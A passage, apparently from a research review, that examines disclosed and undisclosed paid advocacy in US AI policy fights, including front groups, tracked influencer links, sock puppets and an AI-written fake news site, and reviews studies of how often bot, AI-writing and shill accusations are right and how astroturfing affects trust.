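Leading the Future has a dark-money offshoot called Build American AI. Dark-money groups, usually nonprofits, spend on politics without having to name their donors publicly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months of its launch. The heads of Leading the Future spoke to Axios about the new group, so the link between the two was public from the start.

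People close to the group have given conflicting accounts of who controls it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer of Build American AI said "the corporate funders all have a say", though they deal directly with Leading the Future's two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that Moffatt and Vlasto make all the decisions and that OpenAI has never given the network money. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Brockman and his wife had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. Even if that is true, Brockman may still be an indirect funder, because he gives to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

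Build American AI has also advertised nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called The Midas Project, reports that Build American AI used extensive paid advertising to build this list. If those people knowingly signed up, they are real supporters, but their number is weak evidence of how many would have acted unprompted.

Public First Action is a dark-money group too, and it has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes from public records that this money must have come from unnamed donors. Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, and it had given its $20 million on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. That condition also means that NPR's description of Anthropic as backing the super PACs needs qualifying,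 although a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for elections.

Public First Action, a dark-money group that was passing money to super PACs, declined to discuss its donors as a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington, but no other AI-related dark-money group was doing this when the article appeared. Leading the Future named all its donors, though one name was slightly obscure. Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

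These donors kept their names from voters, but nobody posed as a concerned neighbour, and voters could still see that Public First's super PACs were political committees with an agenda.

### The children's safety coalition

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is a harder case because OpenAI's involvement was disclosed in one place but not in another. On 9 January 2026, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they would support a single California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, after previously promoting competing measures. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said openly that the company chose to work with Common Sense Media because the group had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents.

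The coalition then asked other child safety groups for support without mentioning OpenAI. Its emails in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", according to Mysterium VPN, which summarised an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. Common Sense Media had written the measure, so the description was accurate but incomplete. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January, and the Standard found that OpenAI was its only funder. Neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page named the company.

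The Standard learned of this from people at the nonprofits the coalition had approached. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats a quotation from one unnamed leader, who described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. At least two groups withdrew, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

The attribution is strong because it is based on who formed and funded the committee, not on similarities between messages. However, it comes mainly from one newspaper, the Standard. Futurism, which called the coalition a front group, was relaying the Standard's findings, so the number of outlets that carried the story adds little evidence.

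The coalition asked the groups to endorse a list of policy priorities that the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so they may not have connected its name with the ballot measure. A group could agree with every item and still refuse to lend its name to OpenAI. Some had strong reasons to refuse. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child safety advocates in urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. The coalition's presentation also affected news coverage. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, as though the company had found an existing movement to support.

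### Matching posts against a chip bill

Most of the evidence about undisclosed paid advocacy comes from Model Republic, a news site published by The Midas Project. The Midas Project investigates AI companies and often criticises them, and Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes it as an AI safety nonprofit. Its part in the dispute is a good reason to separate what Model Republic's reporters found from what they inferred, but much of what they found is in public posts, links and website code that others can check.

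On 15 January 2026, about a dozen right-wing influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that had received little public attention. The bill would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to US adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. The day before the attacks began, President Trump had formally approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. In Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston found the same phrases in many of the posts. Eight accounts mentioned winning or losing the "AI race", and seven claimed that the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Several blamed Democrats for the bill, although its sponsor and all cosponsors were Republicans.

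Phrases such as "AI race" are so common that eight matches would not be surprising among commentators with similar politics. It is more telling that two accounts used "Democrats and their Deep State partners" and two spelled "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. The letters look alike on screen, so the error is easy to copy but hard to make independently. The two misspelled posts appeared almost three hours apart and were otherwise worded differently, so the one-minute rule that Schoch and colleagues used would have missed them.

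The typo is good evidence that some of the influencers copied from a shared text, but not that anyone paid them. Johnston says so, and suggests that allies could have shared talking points for free. Several of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that has paid influencers for coordinated posts, but he doesn't claim that it organised this one. The Daily Caller News Foundation also reported that no direct evidence linked the influencers to a paid campaign.

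Nvidia stood to gain if the bill failed, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts Johnston could reach did not reply to his questions. He sent them on a Friday night and published the next day, so we can infer very little from their silence.

### Following the tracking links

A later investigation had better evidence, because the posts contained links that recorded who was sending readers to an article. Philip Dowdell, the author of Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, connected more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for the clicks or sign-ups they generate. The method works like this:

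1. **The influencer posts a short link.** It appears to lead straight to an article, and usually comes from Bitly, a service that shortens web addresses.
2. **The link takes a detour.** It usually sends the reader's browser to an address at mycreator.studio, which contains a code for the influencer and the campaign. The browser then moves on to the article almost instantly.
3. **The investigator searches for the detour.** Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links that passed through mycreator.studio. Most had nothing to do with AI.
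4. **The investigator identifies who runs it.** In 2022, the magazine WIRED had identified another web address that Urban Legend used, and links from that address were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the final web addresses also carried a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. None named another source without also naming Urban Legend.
5. **The investigator groups the posts by destination.** Each promoted page counted as one campaign, which gave at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

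Tracking links are routine in advertising. These matter because a middleman, rather than the site that published the article, was counting the clicks, and because most of the posts weren't labeled as sponsored.

The tracked links are fairly good evidence that the influencers were paid. An archived copy of Urban Legend's web software from December 2023 includes its agreement with creators, in which the firm promises them fees for tracked results. One influencer, who had shared more than 100 of the links, publicly invited followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to the firm. Even so, Model Republic says only that the influencers have "likely" been paid. Because the firm pays by results, a post that nobody clicked might have earned nothing.

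Later headlines dropped that caution. The headline of *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) presents payment as established, though the summary below it uses "allegedly". According to the summary of *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026), more than 80 influencers were paid to push Nvidia's chip exports and reached 14 million followers. But Dowdell counted those 80 across all the AI campaigns, only some of which concerned Nvidia. The follower count also measures only the possible audience.

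It is much less clear who hired Urban Legend. The clearest sign that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, has used influencers is a post that mentioned the group and was labelled as an advertisement, so the audience was told. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump. This is weaker evidence of who the client was than the label, since a different client might also have liked the articles.

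Several campaigns helped Nvidia by promoting its chip sales to China, its letter on open-weight AI or an interview with Huang. But a company can benefit from a campaign without paying for it. The posts also did not all benefit one company, since many attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Urban Legend has run campaigns for clients with conflicting aims. It declined to comment.

Some of the promoted articles were probably paid for as well. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written like editorials, ran an unsigned article praising Nvidia's sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. Readers could therefore see an influencer recommend an article without knowing that a sponsor had paid for both. None of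 the sites replied to Dowdell.

### Fake citizens and fake reporters

The Urban Legend influencers were real people, and some may have believed what they posted. But in November 2026, Johnston described in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* more than 400 apparent sock puppets that posed as a nurse's aide, a data scientist, a pencil-sketch artist and other ordinary people. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might be inaccurate.

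Since November 2025 the accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, generally siding with Nvidia on export controls. They replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter limits on chip sales. Some of the posting was careless. One account called a congresswoman's post "simply a lie" three times in eight minutes, and six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words after a damaging news report about him.

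Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business, but he did not identify its client. The same accounts supported a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, so the network probably worked for several customers. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find their source. Whoever paid for the posts about chips wanted what Nvidia wanted, which could be true of an investor or a chip dealer as well as the company itself.

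It is also unproven who sponsors The Wire by Acutus, a news site. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, received questions from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen would only do an interview in writing, and searches found no such journalist. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the group had received an email from Chen in February. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had already given comments to Acutus and described it on LinkedIn as the work of independent journalists.

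Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* showed that AI had almost certainly written most of the news site's articles. The AI-text detector Pangram classed 69% of the 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code was stronger evidence because it contained a "Generate Story Draft" button and instructions for an "AI interviewer". According to records on the site, it published 42 of the articles even though its automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

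The evidence connecting Acutus to a sponsor is indirect. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes as a source, and its articles often favoured Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-heads Leading the Future. Johnston inferred from this that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site.

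Acutus's connection to Novus is plausible, but the evidence that Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles for Leading the Future is weaker. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI. More than a third read like advocacy for particular interests, including drug companies, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican Senate candidates. Novus could have run the site for many clients, or written about AI to please one of them without being asked. If a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Novus ran Acutus, a 70% chance that Targeted Victory commissioned the AI articles if Novus ran the site, and a 70% chance that Targeted Victory was acting for Leading the Future if it commissioned them, the chance that all three are true is only about one in three.

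Futurism judged the links to OpenAI "not a smoking gun". PauseAI, which Acutus had criticised, was less careful and wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site. The site had attracted almost no readers, and by August it had published nothing new since it was exposed. It most directly misled the people who answered its questions, because they thought they were talking to a journalist.

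### Video creators and journalists on the safety side

AI safety groups pay people to spread their message too. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, has sponsored videos by established YouTube creators. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times the combined views of all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

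The sponsors and creators in these cases have acknowledged the arrangement. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the strategy to reporters, and Green did not dispute that his post was paid. He said he wanted to show viewers a variety of views and personally leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Future of Life Institute, another safety nonprofit, said it had funded 30 projects to develop content, and its public application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

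A label on a video is more useful to a viewer than an acknowledgement in a newspaper, and it is unclear from the public statements how clearly every creator labelled every project. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for online creators, required participants to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society. They could choose mild subjects such as workplace automation, and many may have wanted to cover AI anyway. But someone who followed a creator for book recommendations could reasonably want to know why the subject had changed.

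Grants to journalists raise a different problem, because the sponsor may influence which stories get covered without telling anyone what to write. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI and places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article, reports that Tarbell's grants average more than $7,600 per story and can reach $20,000. Much of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, which gives critics a reason to suspect that his motives are commercial as well as charitable.

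Tarbell says that its donors are not involved in the journalism, that an independent panel scores applications, and that its staff neither see nor shape stories before publication. Each funded story names Tarbell as a supporter. Dossier objects that choosing which proposals to fund is a form of editorial power, especially because Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. This criticism is fair, because an organisation that funds only stories about AI's dangers could tilt coverage even if every story were accurate.

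The article quotes the disclosure line in its opening, so it goes too far when it claims that readers have no way of knowing why such a story exists. The line doesn't name Tarbell's donors, so readers who want to know must look them up. Dossier also concedes that there is no public memo giving orders to the reporters. Nothing in its account shows a journalist taking instructions from a hidden sponsor, so these grants are closer to open patronage than to astroturfing.

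### How the cases compare

Alloing and colleagues' two tests, an open sponsor and a genuine public, separate cases that critics of AI lobbying often lump together. Here the speakers include journalists and influencers:

| Case | Did the audience know the sponsor? | Were the speakers genuine? | How well established is the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's campaign spending | Yes, through public filings | Committees campaigning as themselves | Firmly |
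| Build American AI's advertising | The group, but not all its donors | A group campaigning as itself | Its parent is public, other donors unknown |
| Public First Action's gifts to super PACs | The group, but not the donors of at least $5.5 million | Committees campaigning as themselves | Donors unknown |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Not from its emails or website | Real nonprofits, some of them misled | Strongly, mainly by one newspaper |
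| Posts against the chip bill | No sponsor named | Mostly known commentators, payment unproven | No sponsor identified |
| Urban Legend posts | Mostly not | Real people, probably paid | The firm strongly, most clients not |
| Sock puppets supporting Nvidia's position | No | No | Client unknown |
| Acutus | No | No, software posed as reporters | Inferred, not proved |
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | Sponsor acknowledged publicly | Real creators, paid | Firmly |
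| Tarbell's grants | Named on each funded story | Real journalists | Firmly |

The undisclosed advocacy in this record mostly favoured the AI industry or Nvidia's chip sales, while the cases on the safety side mainly involve private donors or sponsors who acknowledged paying. The difference is real, but it partly reflects which side has been investigated more. The Midas Project investigates AI companies, and nobody has looked for covert advocacy by safety groups as persistently and published comparable results.

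Dowdell's search is less vulnerable to this problem than the others because it looked for a type of link, so it would have found Urban Legend's posts whatever their message. Only three of the promoted AI articles, at most about one in eight, took a cautious or pro-safety position. Even so, those three mean that someone probably paid for undisclosed posts on that side too. The proportion might differ at another firm, since Urban Legend specialises in right-wing influencers and a safety group that wanted to reach other audiences would have had little reason to hire it.

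## How often are people accused of being bots or shills, how often rightly, and what follows?

People on social media often call one another bots, but nobody has measured what share of these accusations are right. That would take independent proof of who ran each accused account, which researchers rarely have. Some suspicion is justified, since sock puppets have argued for Nvidia's position on chip exports, and the undisclosed AI accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed studied debated with people on Reddit. But much of the evidence suggests that accusers are often reacting to a person's politics or writing style.

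### How "bot" became an insult

*You Are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2024) was the first large-scale study of bot accusations on Twitter. The researchers collected the English-language replies posted from April 2007 to December 2022 that contained the word "bot" and were still online, about 22 million in all. Many were not accusations, so two annotators sorted 2,000 of the replies by hand, and the researchers trained a language model on the results to sort the rest. The model classified 9.07 million replies as accusations. In a test on replies not used in training, about 94% of its classifications were correct.

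The figure of nine million does not show how common accusations are, because the researchers did not compare it with the total number of replies. It also leaves out accusations that used another word, such as "fake". The trend is more informative. Accusations made up an average of 17% of each year's replies containing "bot" before 2017, and 46% since then.

The meaning of "bot" changed at about the same time. Assenmacher and colleagues analysed each period's accusations with software that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. Up to 2016, the closest words to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and in some years "russian", "paid" and "shill".

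The tweets that drew accusations changed too. In the early years, users accused accounts that posted lines such as "follow me i follow you", and companies that sent every unhappy customer the same reply. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest clusters of such tweets were about political subjects such as elections and Covid-19. In most of the other seven, people were calling each other bots.

To see whether the accusers were right, the researchers looked up Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. More scores were at the human end of the scale than at the bot end. For accusations since 2017, the number of accusers was almost unrelated to the score (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Before 2017, the correlation was a weak 0.23.

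Botometer's own errors could explain part of this result. Also, in more than a third of the direct accusations, the accused account or its tweet was no longer available. If Twitter had removed many real bots, the remaining accounts would make accusers look less accurate than they were. The change in what accusers wrote doesn't depend on Botometer's scores, so it is the stronger reason not to treat an accusation as evidence of automation.

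The change happened in only some languages. Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher, in *Multilingual Bot Accusations*, repeated the analysis in nine other languages and found a similar shift in French, German and Turkish. In Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, people had used "bot" as a political insult since at least 2011. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the word mostly kept its technical meaning. The Korean result is shaky because only about half of the replies the software classed as accusations really were. A search for "bot" would also miss whatever other words South Koreans used for the intelligence agents who had posted by hand.

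### Whom people check in private

Someone who looks an account up in a bot detector presumably wants to know whether it is a bot, whereas a public accusation may be only an insult. For *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Tuğrulcan Elmas analysed the logs of one such detector, Botometer, from September 2020 to June 2023. Most of the 251 million queries came from bulk scans, so Elmas removed users who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day or who made them faster than anyone could read the results. That left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

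The people who made these checks mostly looked up established accounts. Elmas compared the checked accounts with a sample of other accounts that were tweeting in the same period:

| | Checked accounts | Other active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Automatically generated username | 9.6% | 8.8% |
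| Verified | 4.6% | 0.35% |
| Tweeted mainly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

Botometer's users did not check new accounts with a string of digits in their names much more than other accounts, although such accounts are the popular stereotype of a bot. They more often checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions, and rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, who often post repetitively under pseudonyms. People may therefore suspect an account because of what it promotes, but Botometer's users mostly speak English and may not come across many of these fans.

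People tended to check an account when it was unusually active. On the day they were first checked, 24% of accounts appeared in a 1% sample of all tweets, compared with 17% on other days. About 85% of accounts were checked only once, but on 1,859 occasions at least five people checked the same account on the same day. The highest number was 217, for Elon Musk's account on 5 August 2022, when he was in a legal dispute with Twitter over how many bots it had.

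Elmas concludes that public suspicion tracks meaningful signs of automation. The evidence for this is stronger when many people check the same account than when one person does. Of the accounts that many people had checked, 28.3% scored 0.8 or more out of 1, compared with 16.5% of all checked accounts. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22% of the accounts that many people had checked, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. But a suspension doesn't prove that an account was automated, and some of the people who checked an account may also have reported it. Across all checked accounts, the correlation between the number of checks and the score was only 0.05, even weaker than the one for public accusations.

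### Why checked accounts went silent

Elmas also found that 17.1% of checked accounts disappeared from the 1% sample of tweets in the 14 to 104 days after the check. In a comparison group of accounts that were first checked at least 120 days later, 14.3% disappeared over an equivalent period. The gap widened when Elmas adjusted for how active the accounts had been beforehand.

Elmas does not claim that suspicion drives people off the platform. The checks were private, so the owner of a checked account would not normally have known about them. Public accusations may have accompanied some checks, but the logs don't record accusations. Some of the accounts may also have been bots that their operators later abandoned, which would explain both why people suspected them and why they went silent.

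The choice of comparison group could also have produced some of the gap. Nobody can check an account that no longer exists, so accounts that people checked months later must mostly have survived until then. The accounts they were compared with didn't have to survive that long.

An account can also disappear from the sample without going silent. One that tweeted once a day for 90 days would have about a 40% chance of never appearing in a 1% sample. Elmas later looked up 2,500 of the accounts that had disappeared and found that about 70% still existed. Among those with visible tweets, 29% had stopped tweeting for good within a year, compared with 10% of accounts that never disappeared.

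### Opponents look more like bots

Political disagreement makes people more likely to think that a tweet came from a bot. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies with nearly 2,000 Americans. In the first, Democrats and Republicans rated the same eight tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Democrats gave the conservative tweets an average of 4.4, compared with 3.8 from Republicans. Republicans gave the liberal tweets an average of 3.7, compared with 3.2 from Democrats.

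The second study used real tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency and tweets by ordinary users from the same dates. Members of each party again rated their opponents' tweets as more bot-like than those opponents did, by about 0.3 points, and the gap was the same for Russian and ordinary tweets. But members of both parties rated the Russian tweets as about one point more bot-like than the ordinary ones, so a tweet's real source affected their judgement more than their politics did. The study used only eight tweets of each kind, and Schweitzer and colleagues call the Russian ones bot tweets even though the agency employed people to run its accounts.

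In the third study, participants considered the thousands of tweets that had disputed the results of the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. On a scale from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots), Democrats rated the tweets supporting Donald Trump 59 on average, and Republicans rated them 43. The parties did not differ significantly over the tweets supporting Hillary Clinton. This pattern may partly reflect real knowledge, since the bots in the 2016 campaign had mostly supported Trump.

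Other research mostly agrees. *Not our kind of crowd!* found, with samples of 452 and 619 people, that partisanship distorts Americans' ability to identify bots. But Assenmacher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues that found the bias only among more experienced Twitter users, who may have been using "bot" as an insult for people they disagreed with.

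Calling someone a bot can make readers dismiss what they say. In their fourth study, Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 people a tweet praising a politician from the opposing party and told half of them that a bot had posted it. People who thought it came from a bot took the message less seriously, averaging 2.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 among the rest. They also trusted it less, averaging 1.7 compared with 3.0. The bot group had also seen an example of many accounts posting the tweet at once, so the word "bot" alone may have a smaller effect.

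### Accusations of writing with AI

Since ChatGPT's release, people have also accused one another of posting text that a language model wrote. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analysed 25 million comments from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and used a language model to assess 7,500 possible accusations. The share of accusations that used a derogatory label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" accounted for 94% of those labels. Older words for inauthentic posting, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no similar rise.

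Miklian and Katsos then tested whether accusers were picking up real signs of AI. They matched comments that drew accusations with similar comments that did not, and compared them on the features of prose that statistically distinguish AI writing from human writing. Those features did not predict which human-written comments drew accusations. They conclude that accusers were mainly policing who belonged in the conversation.

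This suggests that people can't avoid these accusations just by writing less like a language model. It doesn't show what share of the accused had used AI, which would require proof of how each person wrote their comment. Accusers may also have noticed things the test did not measure, such as an account that replied implausibly fast.

Book reviews contain similar accusations. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) identified 36 reviews that called a book AI-written, including reviews of two books that could not contain text from a language model. The reviewers of those two books seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean generic or repetitive. Seven of the 36 reviews gave no reason. Four pointed to AI output visible in the book, which is much better evidence.

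### How well people recognise AI writing

Most readers are poor at recognising AI writing, and when unsure they tend to assume a person wrote it. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people two discussion threads and asked them to mark every reply by a bot. Participants classified 42% of the replies correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin, probably because they judged most replies to be human when bots had written about 85% of the posts in the original discussions. Only two participants classified every reply correctly. The bots ran on models from 2023 that are now well out of date.

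A more recent experiment used LinkedIn posts, some of which AI had rewritten. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports 856 judgements:

| Who wrote the post | Readers said "human" | Readers said "AI" | Readers didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| A person, with changes by AI | 43% | 43% | 14% |

When readers said "AI", they were right 85% of the time, but only because AI had altered three-quarters of the posts. If it had altered one post in ten, the same readers would have been right about 18% of the time. The share of political comments written with AI may have been even lower in the recent past. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), an AI-text detector flagged fewer than 1% of 3,000 long comments from that year on contentious Reddit forums. At a rate of 1%, about 98% of the readers'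 "AI" verdicts would be wrong. Outside an experiment, people don't judge every post, so their accusations could be more or less accurate than this.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports that frequent users can reliably identify AI-generated text. An accusation from someone who works with these models every day may therefore deserve more attention than one from a casual reader, though regular users' politics could still affect what they say in an argument.

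### What happens to the accused

Very little research has followed people after a false accusation. Assenmacher and colleagues measured the tone of accusations but left their effects on individuals to future work. Using standard software to score toxicity, they found that accusing replies became much more toxic from 2015 and stayed that way from about 2017, with no similar rise in ordinary replies. So the accused often receive abuse along with the accusation.

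Some people accused of being bots try to prove that they are real. Botometer let visitors label an account as human and explain why. In 35% of the explanations in Elmas's data, the writers asserted their identity, and in 28% they said the account was theirs. These responses suggest that some people went to a bot detector to defend themselves. Visitors chose whether to respond, so they don't represent everyone suspected of being a bot.

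People who write carefully may be especially likely to be accused of being bots. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman named Campbell who struggled to communicate as a child, came to rely on writing, and now posts on Reddit as a hobby. "Every time I type out something intelligent, I'm accused of being AI," she wrote. The commenters who accused her seldom gave a reason.

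An accusation can also threaten someone's career. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Many people mocked Granta, which had published the story, for investigating by asking Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was cleared of misconduct before winning.

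Miklian and Katsos argue that better detection software cannot stop such accusations, because accusers are not really trying to identify AI. That may be true, but a reliable test could still help the accused convince everyone else. Desai and colleagues found that the best detectors now flag almost no human writing as AI. A test would be less help to people who had used AI only to correct their grammar, or who were accused of being paid.

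### Accusations of being paid

Almost all of this research is about accusations of being a bot or using AI. The evidence on accusations of being paid is mostly incidental. "Paid" and "shill" appear near "bot" in Assenmacher and colleagues' analysis, and Miklian and Katsos used "shill" and "astroturf" only for comparison. Neither study shows how often people call one another shills or how often those accusations are right.

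Payment is harder to check than automation. Showing that someone like the retired driver is a shill would take a contract, a bank record or a confession.

The leaked emails in King, Pan and Roberts's study of China come closest to a test of whether such accusations are correct. They suggest that people who accused others of belonging to the "50 cent party" were mostly looking for the wrong kind of post.

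Researchers could similarly study the influencers whose tracking links connected them to the marketing firm Urban Legend. They could count how often other users had called these influencers paid before the links came to light, and compare this with accusations against similar commentators who had shared no such links. The comparison would be imperfect, since some of the second group might have had undetected sponsors, but it would give a first estimate of how well accusers can tell who is paid.

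## What does suspicion of astroturfing do to trust in genuine advocates?

Suspicion can also hurt advocates whom nobody has accused. Suppose ten patients' groups write to a legislator about drug prices, and a newspaper then reveals that a drug company runs one of them. The legislator has good reason to discount that group's letter. But front groups imitate real ones, so she may also trust the other nine less, although she has learned nothing specific about them. Edward Walker and Andrew Le reported in 2022 that exposed astroturfing can damage trust in advocacy groups in this way.

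Her doubt has some rational basis, since one hidden sponsor suggests there may be others. But it does harm if she distrusts the nine real groups as much as any remaining front group.

### When scepticism helps

Forged support has fooled many officials. Whether they should be more sceptical depends on how well they can tell genuine letters from forged ones. Suppose an official receives 100 letters, of which 10 are forged. If she learns to check them well, she might reject eight of the forgeries and, by mistake, two genuine letters. Only two of the 90 letters she keeps would then be forged.

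If she merely becomes warier and ignores 30 letters at random, she will on average ignore three forgeries and 27 genuine letters. A tenth of the letters she keeps will still be forged, so her mail will be no more reliable than before.

Distrusting every message is more accurate when most messages are fake. About four in five comments in the net neutrality proceeding were forged, so someone who assumed they were all fake would have been right about most of them, but would also have dismissed about 4 million comments that investigators did not find to be fake.

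To show that scepticism is healthy, an experiment must measure how people treat both real and fake material. Many experiments on this subject measure only one.

### A campaign against limits on executive pay

In 2013, Switzerland voted on a proposal to ban signing bonuses and severance payments for senior executives. The country's main business federation, Economiesuisse, spent eight million francs opposing it. A few weeks before the vote, a job advertisement at the University of Zurich offered students work commenting on online articles. The students were to open fake email accounts, pose as "critical citizens" and argue against the proposal. The public relations agency running the federation's campaign had hired the firm that placed the advertisement. Economiesuisse denied any involvement, and the heads of the two firms said they had acted on their own.

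*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) reports an experiment based on this case with 82 business students at a German university. Some read an anonymised account of the astroturf campaign. Others read a grassroots version, in which a pro-business student association openly joined forces with the business lobby. Average trust in the organisation was 2.8 on a seven-point scale for the astroturf version and 3.6 for the grassroots version, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Students also rated the astroturfing organisation as less authentic, but that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

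The students distrusted the right organisation, but only because they had read exactly what it did. The experiment does not show that they could have recognised a front group on their own.

The experiment also did not test spillover, because each student read about only one campaign. Students rated the grassroots version below the midpoint of the trust scale, and Lock and Seele suggest that astroturfing elsewhere may have made people suspicious of real movements. But the students may just have disliked lobbying, or a group that defended executives' bonuses.

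After rating the organisation, the students estimated how often "such practices" occurred in Germany. Those who thought them more common trusted the organisation less. This is only weak evidence that trust falls further when people believe astroturfing is widespread. Lock and Seele combined the two groups, and students who had read the grassroots version were presumably estimating how common grassroots lobbying was. The estimates also explained only about 10% of the variation in trust. Lock and Seele did not try to change the students' beliefs about frequency, so a general cynicism about politics could explain both the high estimates and the low trust.

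### Warnings that make people doubt everything

News reports about fakes are meant to protect people, but they can also make people doubt what is true. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of Doubt* with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, such as a false news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a third saw no video.

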